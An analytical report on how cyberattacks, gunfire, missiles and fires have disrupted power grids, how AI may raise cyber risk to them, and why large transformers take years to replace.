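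The US government no longer expects prevention to be enough. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) describes a shift in federal strategy away from preventing attacks and towards resilience, meaning the ability to keep working and recover. If attacks become more frequent, preparations for recovery will be useful more often.

### Estimating how much AI adds to the risk

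To estimate AI's overall effect, researchers have to combine its influence on the number of attacks, their success and their harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to do this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The project was led by SaferAI, a research organisation, and published in December 2025. For each kind of attack the researchers multiplied four factors:

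expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Small increases in each factor compound. In this invented example, AI raises all four by half:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 4 | 6 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 1.5% |
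| Customer-hours lost per success | 10 million | 15 million |
| Expected customer-hours lost per year | 800,000 | 4.05 million |

The expected loss becomes about five times as large, although no factor has doubled. If the damage per success had stayed at 10 million customer-hours, the expected loss would still have risen to 2.7 million customer-hours, or 3.4 times the original. Equipment replacement time affects the expected loss only through the damage per success.

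Murray and colleagues started from a baseline with little or no use of AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two tests of hacking skill. For one of the nine scenarios, nine security experts gave estimates with ranges of uncertainty, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For wider coverage, the researchers had language models simulate experts, and a human expert checked those answers for implausible values. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from the ranges and multiplied them, producing a spread of possible totals for each scenario.

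In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected harm. The increase was significantly larger for a hypothetical AI that could reliably complete every task in the two tests. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. AI raised the number of attackers and attempts, the chance of success, and the damage, so its effect was not limited to producing more of the same attacks. Neither beginners nor experts consistently benefited more from AI.

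The finding about damage is less relevant to transformers than it looks, because Murray and colleagues measured harm as economic loss. AI can increase the loss per attack by helping criminals reach larger and richer victims, without breaking any machinery. They also found that AI helped most with getting in, running malicious programs and causing the final "impact", which in the classification they used means interrupting or destroying computer systems and data. One scenario covers a highly capable group disrupting infrastructure, but neither hacking test required the AI to operate physical equipment.

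The numbers are also very uncertain. Human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many groups would attack, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human ones but often lower quantities, and so a lower total risk. If the same was true in the other eight scenarios, human experts would have estimated larger increases than the models did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their method is more useful for showing where people disagree, because two analysts who reach different totals can compare their four factors and see which one differs.

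### Faster break-ins and the same wait

All of these gains come before the physical effect or, at the latest, while operators are restoring service. Booz Allen's models reached a control network in about 16 minutes, while the lead time for a large transformer has run from 80 to 210 weeks. If the models had taken 16 days, a utility that lost a transformer would have waited just as long for a new one.

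Defenders can buy a spare or arrange a temporary supply years before an attack, and faster hacking does not make that preparation less useful. But it does leave them less time to react once an intruder is inside, so they cannot count on arranging a replacement after the first warning. AI-assisted attackers could lengthen the wait for new equipment only indirectly, by destroying several machines at about the same time so that their owners must compete for replacements.

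## What cyberattacks on power systems have damaged

Nobody has publicly reported a cyberattack that destroyed a large power transformer. Attackers have cut power to customers in Ukraine and ruined control devices in Ukraine and Poland. In the attacks where the restoration time is public, customers had power again within about six hours, although operators sometimes needed months to rebuild their computer systems. The table lists five attacks, with the Polish one divided by target.

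| Date and place | Target | Customers who lost supply | Time to restore supply | Equipment lost | Return to normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2015, Ukraine | Three regional distribution companies | About 225,000 | 1 to 6 hours | Communication devices in substations, data on computers | Months |
| 17 December 2016, Ukraine | One transmission substation | Part of Kyiv | Just over an hour | No large machine reported | Not published |
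| 10 October 2022, Ukraine | One substation | Not published | Not published | Data on office computers | Not published |
| 29 December 2025, Poland | More than 30 wind and solar farms | None | No loss of supply | Control devices, some beyond repair | Not published |
| Same day, Poland | Large heat and power plant | None | No loss of supply | None reported | Not published |
| Same day, Poland | Smaller heat and power plant | None | No loss of supply | One controller | Short outage at the plant |
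| July 2026, Britain | One small generator | None | No loss of supply | Not published | Four days |

### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

The 2015 attackers hit three companies in western Ukraine within 30 minutes of each other, according to NDTV's account of a US government report. They disconnected substations, which staff had to reconnect on site. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a reference entry from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, says the operators also had to switch their control centre from automatic to manual operation. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, describes crews travelling to each substation and manually closing the circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect lines.

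The first cyberattack known to have blacked out part of a grid cut power to 225,000 customers for up to six hours, a loss of at most 1.35 million customer-hours. After Storm Arwen in Britain, the 40,000 customers who waited longest for power lost more than twice as many.

The companies took much longer to recover than their customers did. NDTV reported that the affected sites were still running under constraints more than two months later, and according to the lecture notes, full recovery of the computer systems took months. Some communication devices in the substations no longer worked. The outage was still reversible because the lines, breakers and transformers were intact and people could operate them without those devices. But during those months the companies were less able to monitor their networks, so a storm or a second attack could have done more harm than usual.

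Almost a year later, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, an attack on a transmission substation cut off a part of Kyiv that accounted for about a fifth of the city's electricity demand at that hour. Staff of the national transmission company switched the equipment back on by hand. The attackers had built software specifically to operate grid equipment, a technical advance on the 2015 attack, but the blackout was shorter. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also meant to damage equipment but failed because of mistakes in their software.

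In April 2022, weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian defenders stopped a cyberattack on a regional energy company. Farid Safarov, the deputy energy minister, said that two million people would have lost power if it had succeeded. On 10 October that year, a cyberattack caused an outage on a day when Russia was also firing missiles at the grid. Mandiant disclosed the cyberattack more than a year later, without saying how many customers it had cut off or for how long, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from that of the missiles.

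Alvaro Cardenas, who studied the malicious software used in the 2016 and April 2022 attacks, told his university's news service (UC Santa Cruz, 2024) that the first was a show of power without warfare. He saw the second as an example of modern war, in which digital and physical attacks reinforce each other. Physical attacks can delay recovery from digital ones, because a crew that could reconnect a substation in an hour or two may be unable to drive there safely during an air raid.

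### Running a grid by hand

Manual operation worked in 2015 and 2016 because the attackers had opened circuit breakers without damaging them. A breaker normally has its own controls on site, so a technician can close it there even when the control centre's computers are useless. The control centre still has to direct the work, usually by telephone or radio, because closing breakers in the wrong order can overload a line or electrify a wire that somebody is working on.

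Crews also have to take over tasks that computers did before the attack, such as reading meters, reporting the figures and watching for faults that would otherwise have set off an alarm. Keeping one person at each of 50 normally unstaffed substations for a week takes 8,400 hours, or 210 people on 40-hour weeks. A utility with enough technicians to reconnect everyone in an evening may still be unable to run its network this way for a month. The staffing required may explain why so few organisations in the SANS survey said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

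The lecture notes credit the design of Ukraine's grid, which let staff override the automatic controls. If another operator has removed its local controls, or no longer employs anyone who has used them, the same attack could cause a much longer outage without breaking any more equipment. The length of a reversible outage therefore depends partly on staffing and equipment decisions the company made years earlier.

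### Poland, 29 December 2025

The Polish attack came during snowstorms and low temperatures just before New Year. It hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplied heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyberattack response team, compares the attack to arson because its only aim was destruction.

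At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled controllers in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. These controllers send measurements to the local distribution company and carry its commands back. With the controllers disabled, the farms went on generating, since they do not need commands to run, but the company "could not control or monitor them by their intended design," according to a CISA alert quoted by CyberScoop. The company sometimes has to reduce a farm's output, for instance because a line is close to its limit, and without the link somebody may have to drive there to do it.

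CERT Polska warned that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but reported that losing the output of all 30 sites would not have destabilized the Polish power system at the time. *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*, from Thailand's cyber response team, ThaiCERT, puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5% of Poland's output. It also warns that attacks of this kind can severely disturb the grid's frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles, which drifts when supply and demand do not match.

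The two assessments are compatible. Poland belongs to the linked continental European grid, whose operators together keep about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve for sudden losses, and wind and solar farms rarely all produce at full capacity. Poland could have covered this loss on that day, but a grid with smaller reserves might not have been able to.

The attackers had been inside the large heat and power plant's network long before December and had stolen sensitive information about its operations. Security software blocked their attempt to destroy the data on the plant's computers, and the heating stayed on.

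Polish officials disagreed about how close the country had come to a blackout. A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to cutting power to almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. On electricity, CERT Polska's findings are closer to Tusk's view. The minister's figure matches the number of heat customers at the large plant, where the main danger was a loss of heating. Losing heat in a hard frost could have killed people, but it would not have added to the customer-hours lost without electricity.

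#### The second plant

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) revealed that the attackers had also reached a smaller heat and power plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. This was the only Polish site where they are known to have stopped large machinery. At about 7:00 a.m. they shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, which interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity.

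Staff began to restore the plant at about 7:30, although the attackers remained in its network until about 10:10. The staff reset the controllers that the attackers had stopped and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Nothing in this account suggests that the turbine was harmed, so the backups were enough to restore the plant.

One controller never recovered, even after staff reset it, and CERT Polska could not retrieve its data in the laboratory. The attackers also made seven communication devices and three network switches unreachable, which would have slowed the repair. Resetting the controllers allowed a fast recovery but erased records that investigators needed for their analysis, which took more than three months.

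The plant's staff did not at first know they had been attacked. Maintenance was under way, so they blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day; otherwise, the plant's records might still list the shutdown as human error.

#### Who was responsible

Investigators have disagreed about who attacked Poland. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped heavily with that of a group known by names such as Berserk Bear and Static Tundra. The Record reports that in July 2026 the attacks, apart from the one on the second plant, were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service. Dragos had earlier attributed them with moderate confidence to Electrum, the group it holds responsible for the Ukrainian attacks of 2015 and 2016. Electrum overlaps with Sandworm, which Western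 governments link to Russian military intelligence.

Who carried out the attack affects the likelihood of further attacks more than their severity. CERT Polska said that the group it identified had no publicly described history of destructive attacks. If that group was responsible, a second Russian team has become willing to sabotage energy companies.

### Small devices that hold up recovery

Dragos found that the attackers had disabled key control and communication equipment "beyond repair," according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*. Most of these devices are small enough for one person to carry, and manufacturers make them in quantity, so replacing one is much easier than replacing a large power transformer. Losing many at once can still delay a return to normal.

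Suppose a team needs two days to travel to a wind farm, install new devices, load the settings and test the result. Thirty farms would then take one team 60 days, or six teams ten days, even if every replacement device were already in the contractor's warehouse. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a shortage of trained people can limit recovery as much as a shortage of equipment.

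Replacement parts can also run short. Dragos notes that distributed energy sites often share standard configurations, so many owners may need the same device at the same time after an attack. But standardisation also lets one stock of spares serve many sites, and stocking control devices costs very little compared with buying a spare large transformer.

A replacement controller cannot work without settings that specify which switches and sensors it is connected to. Recovery is faster if the company kept a copy of those settings away from the network that the attackers reached. The second Polish plant had backups and recovered quickly. A company without them would have to work out the settings again from drawings or from the memory of whoever installed the equipment.

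CERT Polska found two cases in which protective relays stopped working and would not restart. Operators generally avoid running a line or transformer without working protection, because a fault could then destroy it. The failure of a small relay can therefore keep undamaged equipment out of service until a technician replaces the relay, unless there is a backup, as there usually is on important high-voltage equipment.

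*Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that CISA's alert after the Polish attack told operators to plan for control devices that no longer work, in order to avoid prolonged outages. The advice fits both sides of the argument about replacement time. Waiting for equipment can prolong an outage, as the strong form of the claim holds, but the equipment may be a small control device, and the wait may be for someone who knows how to configure it.

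### The Aurora generator test

Attackers in Ukraine and Poland broke control devices, but nobody has shown that they broke a turbine or a transformer. A US experiment showed that digital commands can do that kind of damage to a large machine. In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory ran the test now known as Aurora for the Department of Homeland Security. Using only digital commands, they made a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator weighing about 27 tons shake, smoke and break apart within minutes.

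The result shows that a cyberattack can do more than switch things off. It is much weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed, because the engineers chose the machine, knew it thoroughly, and faced no staff trying to stop them. Their generator was also far smaller than those in a major power station. The result doesn't apply directly to transformers, which have few moving parts to shake loose.

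In June 2007, after the Aurora test, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the industry's reliability rules, sent utilities an advisory recommending protective measures. The public learned of the test in September, when CNN broadcast a video of the shaking generator. In January 2008 the federal energy regulator approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the US high-voltage grid. The industry had started drafting them before the test. In October 2010, more than three years after the test, NERC issued a further recommendation on Aurora and required utilities to report their progress every six months until they had finished the fixes.

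Stuxnet, which CyberScoop describes as a highly complex US-Israeli operation, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, by outside estimates. Centrifuges are not grid equipment, and few attackers have the resources of two states. Still, the case is evidence that cyberattacks can destroy equipment outside laboratory demonstrations like Aurora.

### How much five cases can prove

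Attackers have repeatedly hacked power companies and have several times gained control of equipment, but customers have either got their power back quickly or never lost it. The insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer bases a general argument on this kind of reversibility. For the grid, the simplest explanation is that the attackers left the heavy equipment intact and staff could operate it. That favours the weak form of the claim about replacement time.

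The British case from July 2026 shows that a plant's downtime may be a poor measure of an attack's severity. *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports that staff spent the four days restoring a plant that a government source called "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity." In *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026), James Griffiths, a former adviser to the intelligence agency GCHQ, says that four days could count as quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. Nobody has published whether staff spent that time replacing devices, rebuilding computers or checking that it was safe to restart.

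The list of cases is almost certainly incomplete. The British source said that the plant was far below the size at which generators must legally report cyber incidents. Investigators found the attack on the second Polish plant only because they doubted the first explanation. The missing cases are mostly small, since an attack that causes a brief shutdown is easier to miss than one that leaves a city without power for a month. Counting them would raise the number of successful intrusions and lower the share that caused serious harm.

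The cause of the blackout in parts of Caracas on 3 January 2026, during the US raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is unclear. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reports that the lights went out at once, without flickering, and that several affected substations had power again within two hours. Grid operators and security specialists told CyberScoop that the visible physical damage to substations was enough to explain the outages. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence institute, points out that US officials never said what their cyber forces had contributed. Cyber and physical attacks may both have contributed, so the blackout cannot safely be counted as a sixth case.

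Five attacks that caused only short outages are too few to rule out a substantial risk of a long one. If each successful attack had a 20% chance of causing an outage lasting weeks, five in a row would still pass without one about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even if the chance were 45%, this would happen about one time in twenty. The calculation assumes that the five attacks were independent and alike, which they were not, so it cannot estimate the real chance.

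Other evidence suggests a lower risk. Russia has had strong reasons to keep Ukraine's grid down since 2022, and its hackers have more experience of attacking grids than anyone else's. Yet it has relied on missiles for lasting damage. If a cyberattack could easily have destroyed the same equipment, Russia would have had reason to use one more often. Its hackers may have lacked the detailed knowledge of each site that Dragos considers necessary for taking control of systems like those in Poland. If so, AI could make this evidence less reassuring by supplying some of that knowledge.

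Faulty software limited the harm in Ukraine in 2016, while in Poland a security program, backups and operators who started repairs within half an hour limited it. Restraint by the attackers is a poor explanation for the short outages. CERT Polska found that the attackers in Poland wanted only to destroy, and if Slowik is right, the 2016 attackers wanted to damage equipment too.

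## What gunfire, missiles and fires show about losing transformers

Hackers are not known to have destroyed a large power transformer, but gunfire, missiles and accidental fires have wrecked or disabled many. These cases are the best evidence of how long customers wait for power after a transformer is lost. Michael Mabee, who has researched physical attacks on the US grid for years, estimated for Marketplace (2023) that there had been about 1,000 such attacks since 2010, ranging from vandalism to elaborate operations.

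These cases may make recovery look easier than it would be after a cyberattack. Bullets and fire usually leave the utility's control centre working, so operators can see which equipment they have lost and send power around it. After an attack through the control system, they might have to do this without being able to trust their screens.

### Seventeen damaged transformers and no blackout

In April 2013, somebody shot at the utility PG&E's Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. Fugere (2014), in the state regulator's presentation *PG&E Metcalf Incident and Substation Security*, counted 17 damaged transformers and six damaged circuit breakers and put the cost of restoration at $15.4 million. Cho (2013), the regulator's investigator, recorded no injuries or customer outages in *Incident Investigation Report*, although some other accounts mention brief outages in nearby neighbourhoods.

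Customers kept their power because electricity could reach them by other routes. Grid operators drew on power stations in Silicon Valley. They also asked homes and businesses there to save electricity because the damage had limited how much the network could carry, according to Power Magazine's *Gunfire Damages Key Transmission Hub in California’s Bay Area System*.

PG&E needed weeks to repair the substation, which is quick for so many transformers, apparently because it repaired most of them instead of buying new ones. *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (Parfomak, 2014), a report for the US Congress, gives factory prices from $2 million for a 230-kilovolt transformer to $7.5 million for a 765-kilovolt one. At those prices, seventeen new transformers would have cost at least $34 million before transport and installation, more than twice what PG&E spent.

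A count of damaged transformers can therefore overstate the harm, because the machines may be repairable and customers may not need them in the meantime. Parfomak wrote 14 months after the Metcalf attack that no US region had experienced simultaneous failures of several high-voltage transformers. His report also discusses Metcalf, so he presumably did not count damage as a failure of that kind if the network absorbed it.

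### Days without power in North Carolina and Utah

On the evening of 3 December 2022, gunfire disabled two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power. On 5 December, Duke Energy (2022) said it had reconnected nearly 7,000 of them. Elsewhere the damage was beyond repair, so crews had to replace large equipment before they could restore power. About 35,000 customers still had no power on 6 December, according to the Associated Press's *North Carolina power cut by shooting could come back earlier than planned* (2022).

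Duke Energy finished the repairs a day ahead of its first estimate and said crews had worked around the clock and pursued several repairs at once. Kummerer (2022) reported in *Power has been restored in Moore County* that virtually everyone had power by 5:30 p.m. on Wednesday. The North Carolina Department of Public Safety's *Governor Offers Reward for Information on the Destruction of Electric Utility Infrastructure* (2022) puts the attack at about 7 p.m. on Saturday, so the longest waits were about 94 hours.

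For most customers, the outage lasted as long as it did because equipment had to be replaced. If the 35,000 customers without power on Tuesday all waited until Wednesday, the blackout totaled roughly 3 million to 4.3 million customer-hours. The 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine cut off five times as many customers but totaled at most 1.35 million customer-hours, because crews there only had to close circuit breakers.

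The repairs cost $4.55 million, according to Duke Energy's written answers to Congress in *Questions for the Record* (Aysta, 2023). Repairs at Metcalf cost more than three times as much, although the regulator recorded no outages there, so repair costs are a poor guide to the harm done. Duke Energy had no estimate of the wider losses. Economic Insight estimates the loss to an average British household without power at £167 a day. At that rate, as a very rough estimate, 3 million customer-hours would be worth about £21 million, several times the cost of the repairs.

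A woman with chronic lung disease also died when the blackout shut off her breathing device, according to WSOC TV's *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack* (2026). Investigators had made no arrests by December 2026. Duke planned to spend $535 million over four years on substation security across its six-state territory, more than a hundred times what the repairs had cost.

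Duke ended the outage in four days only because suitable equipment was quickly available. Aysta explains that a company can use a spare only if it matches the damaged unit. If no spare matches, the company can use a mobile transformer on a trailer or, failing that, order a replacement from a manufacturer.

In September 2016, a shooting damaged a transformer belonging to a small electricity cooperative in rural Utah. E&E News' *Substation attack is new evidence of grid vulnerability* reports that about 13,000 customers lost power for a day and that the cooperative expected to wait at least six months for a repair or replacement, which might cost up to $1 million. While the damaged unit was away, the cooperative relied on a mobile transformer it kept for emergencies.

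The blackout totaled about 312,000 customer-hours. If the customers had waited six months for the permanent transformer, it would have totaled about 57 million. The portable machine prevented more than 99% of those customer-hours without shortening the lead time.

### The fire that closed Heathrow

North Hyde substation in west London had three large transformers, one of them on standby. When one of the other two caught fire at 23:21 on 20 March 2025, the standby unit took over automatically and nobody lost power. The fire then affected nearby equipment, and at 23:49 protection systems switched off both remaining transformers. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that 71,655 customers lost supply.

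The police found no sign of an attack. The fire most likely began because moisture had entered one of the transformer's connections. New Energy World's *Heathrow substation fire caused by moisture in electrics* (2025) reports that the fault was found seven years earlier but never fixed. Such fires are rare. This was the first since 2013 at an in-service British transformer of this class, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to NESO’s North Hyde Report* (2025).

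Engineers restored power to about 42,000 customers within an hour by connecting them to neighbouring substations. By 4 a.m. the cables from those substations were at full capacity, and about 4,900 customers of the main distribution company still had no power. They got it back later that morning, after firefighters let engineers into part of the site and the engineers supplied that part from elsewhere. All customers of smaller network companies had power again by 3 p.m.

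Nobody had replaced a transformer by then. National Grid's *North Hyde Substation Incident* (2025), a series of updates from the substation's owner, called the rearranged network an interim solution. The one undamaged transformer returned to use early on 22 March. When NESO published its review at the end of June, the other two were still out of service. National Grid planned to bring one back that summer and replace the other, which had burnt, by early 2026.

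The North Hyde outage caused at most about 260,000 customer-hours of lost power, less than a tenth of the loss in Moore County, although it cut off more customers. But that total counts Heathrow Airport as a single customer. The airport closed because the outage stopped some of the systems it needed to operate. Its engineers rearranged the airport's own electrical network and restored power to every terminal by about 11 a.m., and staff then had to check that safety systems worked before passengers could return.

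The closure affected more than 270,000 passenger journeys, according to New Energy World, which is more than the number of customer-hours lost in the blackout. The disruption to flights lasted for days, according to the UK Government's *NESO’s North Hyde report*. Three large data centres lost the same supply but kept operating on their own generators. The harm from an outage therefore depends partly on how customers have prepared, which repair time doesn't measure.

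A fire at a PG&E substation in San Francisco in December 2025 followed a similar course. It cut power to 130,000 customers, Chandler reported in *PG&E Continues Restoration Efforts Following Substation Fire Impacting 130,000 Customers*. PG&E (2026) said that hundreds of its staff worked through several nights to build a complex temporary supply, and that permanent repairs continued after power returned.

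### Why a grid can lose transformers and no customers

Utilities build networks to survive the loss of some equipment. National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) gives the example of a large city substation that can still meet peak demand after losing one or two of its transformers. Engineers call the basic rule N-1, meaning that the network must keep working with any one component missing. Customers lose power only if demand is greater than what the remaining equipment can deliver:

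shortfall = demand − capacity of the remaining transformers − capacity available from neighbouring substations

Suppose a substation has three transformers that can each carry 100 megawatts, and its neighbours can supply another 50. Demand is 180 megawatts at the evening peak and 90 at night.

| Transformers lost | Capacity left, including neighbours | Shortfall at the peak | Shortfall at night |
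|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 250 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 150 MW | 30 MW | 0 |
| 3 | 50 MW | 130 MW | 40 MW |

Losing the first transformer doesn't affect customers. After the second loss, the utility can't supply a sixth of peak demand, though it can still meet demand at other times. If the peak lasts six hours and the utility disconnects districts in turn, each customer loses power for about an hour a day. After the third loss, more than 70% of peak demand goes unmet, and the utility is short of power even at night. All three transformers have the same lead time, but the harm from losing one ranges from nothing to a severe blackout.

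The formula accounts for the differences between the real cases. At Metcalf, the other routes had enough capacity for everyone once people cut back on electricity. At North Hyde, they had enough for more than nine in ten of the main distribution company's customers. In Moore County, Duke reconnected only a minority of customers before it replaced the equipment.

Lead time matters even when nobody loses power, because the network has less in reserve until the replacement arrives. Suppose each of the two remaining transformers has a 1% chance of failing in any year. The chance that one of them fails before the lost transformer is replaced is about 1% if replacement takes six months and about 4% if it takes two years. A second failure would cut off customers at peak demand. Frequent attacks would make a long wait riskier, so easier intrusion and slow replacement can increase each other's effects.

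These margins are designed for failures that come one or two at a time. The National Research Council warned that they would probably not be enough against a carefully designed attack on several pieces of equipment. Parfomak called the grid's vulnerability to such attacks an open question, because the most serious ones would require operational information and some sophistication from the attackers.

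### Ukraine after 2022

Ukraine has suffered damage far beyond what those margins allow for. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid* (2024) counted nearly 600 Russian attacks on electricity infrastructure in the first year of the full-scale invasion, most of them on the transmission and distribution network. By early 2023, missiles and drones had damaged or destroyed 41 of the 94 crucial high-voltage substations in government-controlled territory. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated the damage to the electricity sector at more than $9.1 billion.

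The strikes intensified on 10 October 2022. From then until the end of December, the average household spent a total of five weeks without electricity, or about 10 hours a day. That is 840 million customer-hours of outage per million households, more than 600 times the most that the 2015 cyberattack could have caused. Russian hackers also attacked the grid throughout this period, but the Congressional Research Service judged that their effects were limited and brief by comparison.

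#### Sharing out a shortage

Ukraine's grid came close to collapse but never collapsed completely. Operators prevented this partly through rolling blackouts, disconnecting one district for some hours, then reconnecting it and moving on to the next. Each outage is reversible, but the power shortage behind it lasts until crews repair or replace equipment.

Rationing probably reduces the harm, though not the customer-hours lost. A family with power for 14 hours a day can charge phones, cook and run a heating pump, which a family without power for five weeks cannot do. In Brattle's Texas figures, several short outages cost more than one long one, but this may not apply here, because the figures cover outages of at most 16 hours and people who know the timetable can plan around a cut.

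The shortage would have been worse if Ukraine's electricity demand had not fallen by roughly 40% soon after the invasion, as the economy shrank and millions of people left their homes. Some large factories with undamaged production lines also had to cut output because there was not enough power. Lower demand closes a shortfall as effectively as a new transformer does, but it can be far more expensive.

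Auckland, New Zealand, cut its electricity demand in 1998, when cable failures left its business district short of power for a month. According to the National Research Council, the city used rotating blackouts and asked businesses to remove some lamps, run less air conditioning and turn off idle office machines. Demand from these uses fell from 150 megawatts to 75.

#### Finding replacements during a war

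The worst of Ukraine's shortage lasted about three months, from October 2022 to January 2023. Transformers ordered after the strikes began could not have arrived in time to end it. Even in 2010, when lead times were much shorter than they are now, a US factory needed at least five months to fill an order, according to Parfomak.

Ukraine relied instead on equipment that already existed. Before the invasion, its operators had stockpiled spares, modernized parts of the network and modelled possible emergencies. Other countries supplied equipment, and in November 2022 European companies received an urgent request to donate spare parts. Donated parts had to match Ukraine's grid, much of which used Soviet-era designs that few manufacturers still made. Russian strikes had also hit some of the Ukrainian firms that made this equipment.

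By spring 2023 the shortages had eased and in places had ended. The Congressional Research Service credits both the emergency repairs and a decline in Russia's capacity to strike, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. The length of Ukraine's crisis depended on how often Russia attacked as well as on how quickly Ukraine could find and install equipment. For example, if crews restore three transformers a week, the number out of service grows by two a week when strikes disable five, and falls by two a week when strikes disable only one.

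This supports part of each side's case. Destroyed equipment made the blackouts far worse than any a cyberattack has caused, as people who stress replacement time would expect. But it took hundreds of strikes, and the grid would have started recovering if the attacker could damage equipment only once. Cyberattacks would have a comparable effect only if they broke heavy machines repeatedly.

#### From transformers to power stations

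The recovery did not last because Russia resumed its strikes. In early 2024 it hit hydroelectric and other power plants, and the shortage of generation became harder to manage than the damage to substations. Replacing a transformer restores supply only if there is electricity to send through it. Available generating capacity had already fallen from 37.6 gigawatts at the time of the invasion to 13.6 at the end of 2022, partly because Russia had captured power stations. By April 2023 it had recovered only to 18.3 gigawatts.

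In January 2026, after further strikes had left many people in Kyiv without heat and electricity in a hard frost, President Volodymyr Zelensky declared a state of emergency in the energy sector. Nearly four years of repairs and donations had kept the grid running but had not restored the spare capacity that lets an undamaged grid lose a transformer without cutting anyone off.

### Cyberattacks and physical damage compared

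The American and British cases weaken the strong form of the claim about replacement time. Customers in these cases did not have to wait for a manufacturer to build a new transformer. The loss of one transformer in Utah and the loss of two in London may each have caused fewer customer-hours of outage than the 2015 cyberattack, which broke no heavy equipment.

Moore County and Ukraine fit the weak form better. The customers who waited longest for power depended on damaged equipment that operators could not bypass. Ukraine is the only case here in which damage exceeded the spares and spare capacity of an entire national grid.

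The table compares these cases with the main cyberattacks. Repair time means the time to repair or replace the equipment, or to return to normal operation, whichever is known.

| Case | Customers who lost supply | Hours without supply | Customer-hours lost | Equipment lost | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015, cyberattack | About 225,000 | 1 to 6 | At most 1.35 million | Communication devices, data on computers | Months |
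| Kyiv, 2016, cyberattack | Part of the city | Just over 1 | Not published | No large machine reported | Not published |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025, cyberattack | None | 0 | 0 | Control devices, some beyond repair | Not published |
| British generator, 2026, cyberattack | None | 0 | 0 | Not published | 4 days |
| Metcalf, 2013, gunfire | None recorded by the regulator | 0 | 0 | 17 transformers and 6 circuit breakers damaged | Weeks |
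| Utah, 2016, gunfire | 13,000 | About 24 | About 312,000 | 1 transformer | At least 6 months expected |
| Moore County, 2022, gunfire | About 45,000 | Up to about 94 | About 3 million to 4.3 million | Several large pieces of equipment | 4 days to restore supply |
| North Hyde, 2025, accidental fire | 71,655 | Under 1 for most, up to about 15 | At most about 260,000 | 1 transformer destroyed, 1 damaged | More than 3 months for both; replacement planned by early 2026 |
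| Ukraine, October to December 2022, missiles and drones | Households across the country | About 840 for the average household | About 840 million per million households | 41 of 94 crucial substations damaged or destroyed by early 2023 | Worst shortage eased after about 3 months; strikes later resumed |

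## Why a large transformer takes years to replace

A factory can build a large transformer in months, but buyers wait years for one. Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026) reports that manufacturers still make these machines in largely the same way as when engineers invented them. In 2010 a US factory needed at least five months to fill an order. By mid-2025 the average wait was 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. The work has changed little, so most of the increase comes from waiting for factory capacity, materials or parts. The same attack could therefore do more harm in some years than in others, as waiting times change with the market.

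### Designing a machine for one place

Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and one MVA is roughly the capacity to carry a megawatt. A buyer specifies this rating, the voltage on each side, the space available and the impedance, which is the transformer's opposition to alternating current. Impedance limits the current in a short circuit and determines how transformers connected in parallel share a load.

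Suppose one of a substation's two 100 MVA transformers breaks. The utility finds a replacement with the right voltages and rating, but its impedance is 15%, while the surviving unit's is 10%. Load divides in inverse proportion to impedance, so the surviving unit carries three fifths of it. At a demand of 200 megawatts, its share would be 120 megawatts, which is more than its rating. To protect it, operators would have to limit the pair to about 167 megawatts, so the substation would lose a sixth of its capacity even though both transformers work.

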